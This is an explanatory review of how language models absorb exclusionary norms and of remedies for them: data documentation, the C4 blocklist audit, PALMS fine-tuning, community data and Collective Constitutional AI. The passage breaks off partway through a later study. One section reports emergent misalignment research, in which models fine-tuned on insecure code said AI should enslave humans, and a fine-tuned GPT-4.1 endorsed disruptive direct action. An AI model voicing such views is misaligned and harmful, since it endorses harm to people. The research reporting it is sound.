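# Methods against exclusionary norms in language models: targeted fine-tuning, public input and pluralistic alignment

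## What are exclusionary norms, and what does documenting the training data do about them?

An exclusionary norm is an assumption that treats one social category as the standard and omits or denies people outside it. Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, and the models pick up the assumptions in that writing along with the grammar and facts. If most texts in a collection describe a family as a married man and woman with children, the model will tend to describe a family that way too, whoever is asking.

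Researchers have proposed that developers record what went into the training data, train the model further on a small set of hand-written answers, ask members of the public to write the principles the model should follow, or design it to represent several views instead of one. It matters whether each remedy helps the people whom the norm leaves out or just replaces one narrow default with another.

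### The definition and the harm

The term "exclusionary norms" comes from a group led by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists it among 21 risks. In the paper's example, a user asks "What is a family?" and the model answers that a family is a man and a woman who get married and have children. That answer excludes single parents, same-sex parents, unmarried parents and couples without children. The exchange is a fictitious illustration of the risk, not a real model's output.

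There was less real evidence at the time. Some of it came from related technology. For example, some programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person would link a name like "Max" only to "he" or "she", not to "they". For language models themselves, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which often answered "America" when the right answer was a rarer name, such as that of a town in Namibia.

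An exclusionary norm differs from a stereotype, which attributes a trait to a group, and from poor performance, where a system makes more mistakes for some people than for others. For example, a face-analysis tool that sorts everyone into male or female may make few errors by its own standard and still have no category for some of the people it analyzes.

Weidinger and colleagues call the burden on those people a "psychological tax". For example, a woman who asks for help with a letter about her wife may first have to correct the model's assumption that she has a husband, and may have to do it again the next day. A model can also become outdated as norms and language change. "Queer" went from a slur to a self-description, and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made the singular "they" its word of the year in 2019. A model trained on the writing of one period keeps that period's categories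 until somebody updates it. The DeepMind group borrows the phrase "frozen moment" to describe this. If people then publish text that uses the model's phrasing, that text can enter the next model's training data and strengthen the old norm.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that inferring what is usually true is often useful. A model that infers a human, male, Western person from the name "Ludwig" will mostly be right, and a model that never made such inferences would be tiresome to use.

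### How a model arrives at a default answer

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across billions of passages, and the developer adjusts it after each error. The resulting base model can continue any text but has had no training in how to behave. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to change the model's behaviour. When the dataset pairs instructions with good responses, developers call it instruction tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the developer trains a second model to predict which response people will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

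The finished model still has many possible answers to a question, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word and a separate rule picks one. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that this rule may contribute to exclusionary norms, because a common version always picks the most probable word.

Suppose 70% of texts define a family as a married man and woman with children, 20% as people who live together and care for each other, and 10% as people related by blood or adoption, and a model has learned these shares perfectly. The definitions users see then depend on the rule for choosing among them. Developers can use a number called the temperature to set a rule between always choosing the most probable definition and choosing each definition in proportion to its share. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

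| Rule for choosing | First definition | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to probability | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Always the most probable | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The majority definition in the data has become the only one in the output, even though the model made no error in learning the data. A real model picks words one at a time rather than whole definitions, but its output narrows in the same way. The method in the first row doesn't solve the problem either, because each user gets one definition at random, and seven users in ten still get the exclusionary one.

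Fine-tuning can narrow a model's range of answers before any choice rule applies. RLHF rewards whatever raters tend to prefer, so a modest preference among raters can make the model almost certain to give the preferred answer. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gathers earlier studies in which fine-tuned models expressed a narrower range of ideas than their base models, and reports that adjusting the choice rule afterwards did not close the gap. Exclusionary norms show in the default answer that training and the choice rule together produce when a user specifies no perspective, culture or group.

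### Measurements in recent models

The broadest recent test, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), concerns countries. It tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. No question mentions a place. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the US answer, which would have been correct by coincidence 26% of the time. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

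The most common form was fairly mild. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unasked. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the tilt ranged from almost none in Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points in Grok 4.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models with their own base versions. Instruction tuning made the models list more answers per question and treat countries that share a language more evenly, so that answers for Spain or Mexico displaced those for Bolivia less. It also increased the bias toward American answers in every model family they tested, because the extra answer was so often the American one. These results bear directly on the remedies, but the questions were factual, and a model could behave differently on questions of value.

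*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the DeepMind example because it deals with family and gender. For the study, 100 people wrote 640 short texts, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were asked to rewrite as journalism or as humour. When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in under 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often supplied a gender that matched stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Some rewrites also assumed that couples consist of a man and a woman. For example, when a text began with Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o turned Eli into a woman. Such cases, together with several other kinds of error outside the main count, made up only 2.2% of the data. Both models are now well behind the best available.

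Rios-Sialer found a similar default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When asked for a love story about a nurse, it typically wrote about a woman in love with a man. It wrote about same-sex couples more often when the story's opening made the nurse male. Even then, it sometimes still made the nurse a woman, including after the words "nurse and his partner".

Other results point the opposite way. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models were asked to state individuals' sexual orientation, and all four named sexual minorities far more often than they occur in real populations. GPT-4o-mini described only 7% of 500 men as heterosexual. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce with and without a named culture. Without one, the metaphors for time and death leaned American, but no one culture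 was favoured throughout. One reading is that the norm takes effect when the prompt doesn't mention the subject. Models overrepresent sexual minorities when asked about sexual orientation, but leave gay people out of love stories when the prompt doesn't mention it. A developer who tested only with direct questions would miss this omission.

### What the taxonomy recommends

In the 2022 taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues list several mitigations for exclusionary norms. Developers can increase the representation of marginalised groups and attend to specific needs in each application. Two other methods aim at the problem that a model's training text comes from a fixed period. Developers can build models that keep learning as the available text changes, or that look up information in an outside collection, which is easier to update than the model itself. They can also fine-tune on targeted answers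 to sensitive questions. The taxonomy's example, from a 2021 method called PALMS, is "What makes a person beautiful?", where the desired answer discusses how subjective beauty is without promoting a standard ideal.

Data documentation is a written record of where a dataset came from, whom it represents, what its makers filtered out and what is missing. The taxonomy places it under the neighbouring risk of stereotypes, but it is just as relevant to exclusionary norms, because every other method on the list depends on someone knowing which groups the data leaves out.

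### Datasheets and data statements

The best-known format is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their version has seven groups of questions: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and cleaning, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

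A few of the questions bear directly on exclusionary norms. Is the dataset a sample of a larger set, and if so, is the sample representative, and how did anyone check? Does the dataset identify subpopulations, for instance by age or gender, and how are they distributed? Did the makers remove any instances, and did they save the raw data? Over what period did they collect the data? Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the answers, because they want the makers to think about their choices while there is still time to change them. In trials at two large American technology companies, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them among the others.

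In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a companion format for language data, the data statement. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, it records details such as the speakers' demographics and the variety of language they use. It is more directly relevant to exclusionary norms because it covers who is speaking as well as what the dataset contains.

Both formats work well for a dataset that someone assembled on purpose, but much less well for a web scrape, because nobody knows who wrote most of the text. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also state that datasheets are not a complete solution to unwanted bias.

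### What an audit of a web corpus found

Researchers can still document a scrape after the fact. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, contains 365 million English documents that Google researchers took from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and used to train T5, among other models. One of their cleaning filters removed every document containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, which was first drawn up to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without that filter and examined the roughly 30 million documents it had removed.

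Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into groups that were largely sexual in content. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues searched for mentions of various identities and found that the filter was most likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations. They read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual; several dealt with same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the documents in that sample were therefore the kind the filter was meant to remove, but the rest included text from which a model could learn that some families have two mothers.

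The filter also removed some varieties of English much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical tool to classify each document by variety.

| Variety of English | Share the filter removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The tool was trained on tweets matched to census areas, so its labels for web pages are rough, but a gap between 42% and 6.2% is hard to attribute to noise. In the earlier hypothetical, 70% of texts share one definition of family. If a filter removed 6.2% of those texts and 42% of the rest, that share would rise to 79% before training began.

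Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists of this kind at all. However, dropping the list would have a limited effect, because the larger gap is in what the crawl collected. By their figures, African American English made up only about 0.11% of the collection before blocklist filtering. About half of the pages were hosted in the United States, and India, with its many millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

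### Whether a record changes anything

Some experimental evidence suggests that documentation changes what engineers notice. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave machine-learning engineers an unfamiliar face-recognition dataset and had them think aloud as they worked. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to work out what the problem was. The study used images and a single exercise, and it does not show whether the engineers' eventual models would have treated anyone differently.

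*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared the documentation of public datasets with what full documentation should contain. The sections on uses and motivation were the most complete. The sections on collection and processing, where a blocklist like C4's would be recorded, were the least complete and often empty.

Commercial developers disclose little. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by academic researchers, companies scored an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before (on a partly different set of questions), and training data was among the subjects on which they were most secretive. Laws have begun to require more disclosure. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. California's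 AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets that covers, among other things, the period of collection and whether they cleaned or modified the data. Neither law requires developers to measure whose writing the cleaning removed. That omission matters because C4's word list and code were public from the start, yet the filter's lopsided effect came to light only when outsiders ran the comparison.

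The main objection to documentation is that it does not change a model's output by itself. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of voice datasets, describes a feedback loop in which a record helps against bias when a practitioner reads it and then rebalances the data, gathers more varied data or fine-tunes the model. But a practitioner may read the record and do none of these. After training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers discovered that a bug had left test questions in its training data. According to Dodge and colleagues, retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers analysed the effect instead. Even a team willing to pay for changes may find that few texts exist to fill the gaps in its data.

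The usual reply is that developers cannot correct a gap they don't know about. The C4 audit supports this, since the people who chose the word list wanted to remove offensive pages and presumably didn't know they were also removing discussions of marriage law. But the reply supports documentation only as a first step, which works best before pretraining, when developers can still easily drop a filter or add a source. If they learn of the gap after the model is trained, they have to correct the model's answers instead.

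## Can fine-tuning on a few chosen answers change a model's norms?

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison, both then at OpenAI, reported in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that fine-tuning GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers was enough to change how it responded on sensitive subjects. They argued that training a new model for every set of values was impractical, so they looked for a way to adjust an existing one.

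### The seven steps of PALMS

Solaiman and Dennison first chose eight categories of subjects they considered sensitive: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice and inequality, political opinion, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. They then wrote down the position the model should take on each. Under human characteristics and behaviour, for example, the model was to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective, because promoting one standard of normality risks reinforcing "unhealthy, unattainable, or imperialist ideals".

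The third step is to write questions. Of the 80 questions, 70 covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, including "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted categories where the model had done badly at first.

In the fourth step, a professional writer answered the questions. For the ten targeted ones, the writer worked from outlines based on the positions. The answer on beauty explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations, and that some people care most about faces, others about personality or body shape. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, but the model trained on them wrote poorly and tended to give more biased answers.

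The fifth step is fine-tuning. The model went through the 80 pairs twice, which for the largest version of GPT-3 meant about 40 small adjustments. The sixth step is to test the model, and the seventh is to repair whatever problems the test exposed. Solaiman and Dennison did one round of repairs. Their early trials suggested that about 60 examples were enough, but those trials measured punctuation, length and whether the model answered the question, so they don't show how few examples are needed to change a model's values.

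### The test and its results

Solaiman and Dennison tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared each base model with its values-targeted version and a control version. They fine-tuned the control on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that took no particular stance, to check whether good prose alone would improve the answers.

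Each model answered 40 new questions, five per category, three times each. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The Perspective API, an automated tool, estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic. In a separate test, the models completed phrases such as "She was very" hundreds of times, and the researchers recorded the most common descriptive word for each gender, religion and race.

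The values-targeted models got better ratings than the base and control models at every size, and the largest models improved the most. The average ratings for the 175-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Category | Base model | After PALMS |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
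| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The largest base model had the highest toxicity score of any size, and its values-targeted version had the lowest. The control models fell in between, so fine-tuning on well-written text also reduced toxicity, but by less. Values-targeted fine-tuning did little damage to other abilities. On 12 of 18 standard tests, such as arithmetic and trivia, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier score, and its worst loss was about two points.

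When asked "Who is the most beautiful person?", the base model described an old man with grandchildren and no wife. The values-targeted model's answer was that it depends on whom you ask, and it mentioned cultural trends and inner beauty. The answer also included the claim that some people consider race or nationality most important, which does not fit the intended position.

According to Solaiman and Dennison, 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model was doing more than repeating its fine-tuning data. They suspect that it drew on pretraining text that already expressed similar attitudes. If so, the method may work less well for people about whom the pretraining data contains little, such as those whose pages a filter removed. The model improved most on questions about beauty and likeability, the subject of two of the five targeted examples printed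 in the paper. It improved least on terrorism, which none of those examples covers. Each category average is based on only 15 answers.

The word counts were less encouraging. In the largest base model, the top word for Muslims was "Brotherhood", an apparent reference to Islamism. After PALMS it was "Heterosexual", which Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge as a new bias. Smaller values-targeted models still produced "Terrorism" and "Isil". For women, the largest model's top word changed from "Mom" to "Lady", and one smaller model's was "Tomboy" after fine-tuning. For men, the largest model's top word after fine-tuning was "Computer", which shows that a single top word is a crude measure.

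### Whether better scores mean a more inclusive model

The raters judged how closely an answer followed positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written. A high score therefore shows that the model adopted the chosen norm, but not whether that norm includes more people. A team that wrote the opposite positions and gave its raters the opposite guide could in principle report equally good results. Solaiman and Dennison suggest training a comparison model on opposite values, but did not do so. However, the toxicity scores did not depend on their guide, and most excluded people would welcome several of the positions, such as opposing prejudice against protected groups.

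The test also barely covered norms about families. Only one of the 40 questions, "Should two men be allowed to marry?", asks directly who may form a couple. The base model's answer to "When should I propose?" was already gender-neutral. The values-targeted model's answer was too, but it added advice about feelings and readiness, and Solaiman and Dennison point out that tying marriage to love can impose a Western idea of it. In that example, fine-tuning didn't make the answer more inclusive of same-sex couples and may have made it less inclusive of people from other marriage traditions.

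Every test question raised a sensitive subject openly, so the ratings could not detect omissions like those in the love stories about nurses. The word counts came closer to detecting them, but they covered only "she" and "he" because the method could not separate the singular "they" from the plural. The gender test therefore left out people who are neither men nor women.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and Pavasovic, 2024) examined 16 models at different stages of training on human preferences. It found that this training can amplify the base model's existing stigma against transgender and nonbinary people, and that popular bias tests miss this because they focus on binary gender.

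### Toxicity filters and text from the community

Well-meant fine-tuning can make a model worse for the people it is supposed to protect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of reducing toxicity on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. One was fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and the three others steered or filtered the output. With one of the steering methods, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, increased by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

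The original model's perplexity was also about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and the ratio approached 400 with another steering method at its strongest setting. Human judges found that the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when a prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Labellers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse targets minorities and names them. A model trained on such labels learns to avoid the dialect and the names along with the insults, much as C4's word list removed pages about same-sex marriage.

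PALMS trains on hand-written answers, so it does not inherit this fault directly. Its toxicity scores might inherit it, because they come from the Perspective API, which Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge tends to flag identity terms and African American English. A model could therefore improve its score by mentioning gay people less.

The opposite approach is to train on what the excluded group writes. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ people about stereotypes that had harmed them and built 45,540 sentence pairs from the replies. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to queer people, and the other applies it to straight or cisgender people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the first sentence a higher probability, so 50 is neutral. The researchers fine-tuned 16 small models, once on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues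 and once on tweets from LGBTQ+ discussions. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news articles and to 49.5 with the tweets.

Felkner and colleagues conclude that a community's own words are a better corrective than journalists' reports about it. The near-perfect average for the tweets is misleading because scores above and below 50 cancel out. Eight models scored above 50 and eight below, one of them as low as 36.7, which means it now attached the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people than to LGBTQ+ people. Fine-tuning also helped much less with stereotypes about smaller groups, including nonbinary and asexual people. Each dataset had about four million sentences, so WinoQueer is evidence that the source of the data matters, but not that a small dataset is enough.

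### How far a small dataset's influence spreads

These experiments used models that are now obsolete, but later research has confirmed that example answers strongly influence a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics during training. Fine-tuning on example answers set the models' positions, often very early. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, instead became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

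People usually choose datasets such as WildChat and Alpaca to teach a model to follow instructions, but training on them also shapes the model's values. Later training on human preferences barely changed those values, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets differ mostly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some training methods did shift the models' positions. A developer who wants to correct a norm should therefore look first at the example answers used to teach the model to follow instructions.

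Such answers also influence what a model says on very different subjects. Solaiman and Dennison welcomed this in 2021, because it allowed ten targeted questions to improve answers across eight categories. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found a harmful case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, say for a class. Betley and colleagues infer that a model learns the apparent intent behind its examples as well as their content.

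In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) repeated such experiments with eight models and 13 datasets. Training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, which supports the idea that the answers are responsible. But models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour differed in what they did wrong. Discrimination was only one of the eight behaviours measured, so an average score can hide a rise in it. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training affects other behaviour.

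*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to PALMS. It reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 polished, defensible answers, with no harmful data. One set contained 50 pieces of workplace advice, on topics such as hiring and performance reviews, that took the affected employee's side and explained individual complaints as structural problems. Training on this set moved the model left on unrelated topics, about 90% as far as training on 200 openly left-leaning answers about economics did. The fine-tuned model also endorsed disruptive "direct action" against fascists.

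A company could easily write such a dataset to make its assistant more inclusive, and would get a political slant it had not chosen. The assistant might better serve employees who had felt left out, but its new default would exclude conservative users. Aiming for balance may not prevent a slant, since training on economics answers written to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that even training a model to support certain teams changed its political answers, for no clear reason.

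Graham and colleagues diluted the training data with an equal amount of ordinary assistant conversation. The left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one lost most of it. The PALMS training data had seven broad questions for every targeted one, which may have had a similar effect. But its 40 test questions all fell within the chosen categories, so they could not have revealed a shift elsewhere. Graham and colleagues also found that developers can get a warning before fine-tuning by putting five of the training examples into the unmodified model's prompt. The model's answers tend to move in the same direction as they would after fine-tuning, though less far.

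Some of the spread is beneficial. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work in which training on specific good traits improved behaviour broadly. Other changes don't carry over from one answer format to another. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), models learned to match the public's multiple-choice answers to survey questions. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others, but the models' free-form answers did not noticeably change. A developer who checks only multiple-choice results could therefore believe a norm is gone when it still appears in the free-form answers users read.

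### Who chooses the positions

Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on US and international human rights law, which they say was the perspective they felt able to model. On health, they oppose non-conventional medicine as a scientific alternative to medical treatment, count traditional herbal medicine as non-conventional, and cite a Californian licensing law. This is sensible protection against quackery, but it also makes one country's medical system the standard. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) adds that 74% of the raters were white and 77% were between 25 and 44.

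Solaiman and Dennison present their positions as a template that other groups can replace with their own. A small organisation could write eighty answers, so a group that a model leaves out need not wait for the text on the web to change. But Solaiman and Dennison admit that producing datasets for all the cultures a model affects would be "a difficult feat", and that choosing one position for a large group can silence minorities within it. A group that writes its own answers also needs a developer willing to use them.

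The low cost also makes the method available to people with other aims. Solaiman and Dennison write that "nearly any position" could in theory be instilled this way, given the breadth of GPT-3's training data. The experiment by Graham and colleagues supports this claim. Its right-leaning economics answers passed OpenAI's moderation checks, and the model fine-tuned on them volunteered extreme views in 28% of its answers to open questions about social groups, compared with none before. PALMS can therefore make a model's default norms broader or narrower, depending on who writes the answers.

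Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) argue in *Desired behaviors* that by speaking of "desired behaviour", developers turn a political conflict over values into a technical task and obscure who desires it. PALMS is less open to this criticism than most methods because its positions and the reasons for them are published. Solaiman and Dennison also insist that members of affected communities must inform any position that concerns them. None of the seven steps in PALMS provides for this, although a developer could ask the public to write the positions in the second step.

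## Does public input make a model's norms more inclusive?

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. They then trained a model on the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that, to their knowledge, it is the first language model fine-tuned on principles that the public supplied collectively. In PALMS, two researchers had written the positions themselves.

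### How a constitution trains a model

The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A constitution here is a written list of principles for judging a model's responses, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." In the first stage of training, the model revises its own responses to fit principles from the constitution, and the developer fine-tunes it on the revisions. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of responses, and a grader model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The first model then learns to produce the kind of response the grader picks. This stage resembles RLHF, except that the grader's choices replace those of human raters. Anthropic still used human ratings to teach its models to be helpful.

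In ordinary RLHF, a model's values are implicit in thousands of separate choices by raters. A constitution puts them in a document that people outside the company can read, dispute and write. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that the company experimented with public input because its own employees had written Claude's constitution, which gave them an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values.

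### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because people in earlier trials had been unsure what to propose. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

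CIP removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Some of these decisions were judgement calls, such as rejecting a proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record.

Polis also places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides them into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, which set the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many ideas and they knew that a document of that length worked in training. The cut-off therefore doesn't reflect a judgment about how much agreement a principle should need.

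Finally, Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting Public constitution has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, which they call the Standard constitution.

### Whom the consensus score protects

To calculate group-aware consensus (GAC) for a statement *s*, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each opinion group would agree with it, and multiplied the results:

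GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*)

Each additional group adds a term to the product. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose 90% of participants form one group and all of them support a statement, while the other 10% form a second group and only 20% of them support it. Overall support is 92%, but the score is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the statement fails.

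This protection covers only people the software has identified as a group. For example, two opinion groups of equal size might each have 95% agreement with a statement before some members of the second group switch together to opposing it.

| Extra dissenters, as a share of all participants | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Passes |
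| 3% | 95% | 89% | 0.85 | Passes |
| 10% | 95% | 75% | 0.71 | Fails |

In a sample of 1,002, 3% is about 30 people. If those 30 were, say, all the nonbinary participants, and they all objected to a rule about how the model should discuss gender, the rule would still enter the constitution, because blocking it would take nearly a tenth of the sample. If Polis had put them in their own group, their opposition would have brought the score close to zero. But Polis forms groups from votes on all the statements, so a minority that mostly votes like everyone else and objects to one rule will not appear as a group.

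The score also lets a large enough minority keep out a rule it dislikes, but the minority can't get a rule adopted if other people reject it or have no opinion on it, because a "pass" doesn't count as agreement.

Two of the researchers' own starting statements illustrate this. One was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and the other was that it should respect non-Western perspectives. Neither appears in the Public constitution, so both presumably scored below the cut-off. The examples of rejected statements in Huang and colleagues' appendix include neither, and it is unclear whether both opinion groups were lukewarm or one group opposed them. Participants supported treating everyone equally but did not agree on giving anyone priority. They endorsed several statements on human rights and equal treatment, and rejected one that AI should not be trained on principles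 of diversity, equity and inclusion.

### What the public's rules contain

The researchers estimated that the two constitutions share about half of their concepts. The public's rules emphasise impartiality and being easy to understand more than Anthropic's do, and they describe behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. One of the public's principles, on being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, had no close match in Anthropic's document.

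Two other principles are relevant to exclusionary norms. One favours responses that encourage acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. The other favours the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer". For the question "What is a family?", this principle would favour an answer that describes several kinds of family.

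However, only the Standard constitution has a principle favouring the response that assumes least about the user beyond what the conversation supports. This principle would help a woman who wants to write a letter to her wife. The Standard constitution also has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, while the Public constitution has none. The American public's rules therefore offered more to disabled Americans but less to people in other countries, who had no vote.

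The emphasis on impartiality could help or harm excluded people. A model that presents all sides of whether two men should be allowed to marry includes the views of gay couples, but it also treats their marriages as open to debate.

### How the trained models behaved

To compare the constitutions, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The Public and Standard models scored almost equally on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (85.6% and 85.2%).

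The clearest difference was on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, with the largest improvements on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small". The result is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about exclusionary norms, because a model can stop attributing bad traits to gay people while still assuming that every user is straight.

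The Public model's answers to opinion polls matched Americans' answers less closely than the Standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's rules on impartiality made the model decline to give opinions more often. If they are right, the lower match results from following the public's rules and isn't evidence that the process failed.

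Human raters also compared the models in conversation and found them about equally helpful. On a second scale, the Standard model scored 22 and the Public model 0. Huang and colleagues call this scale "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better. The difference was only just statistically significant, and on the usual Elo scale a 22-point gap means the higher-scoring model wins about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

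Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution, and they offer sample conversations instead. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. When asked for a very scary story, the Public model refused, in keeping with a public principle that favours the "least scary" response. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out such differences, so the examples show that the constitution can change a model's answers but not how often it does.

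The training may also have reduced the differences between the two models. Both were trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. For example, a principle about disability can have little effect on a model if none of the prompts involve disability.

### Which principles models follow

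Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, directly tested whether a model follows the principles it is trained on. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on Anthropic's 58 principles and had it answer 300 prompts. A separate copy of Llama 3 then judged which answer fitted each principle better, the fine-tuned model's or the original model's. A score above 50% means training brought the model closer to the principle.

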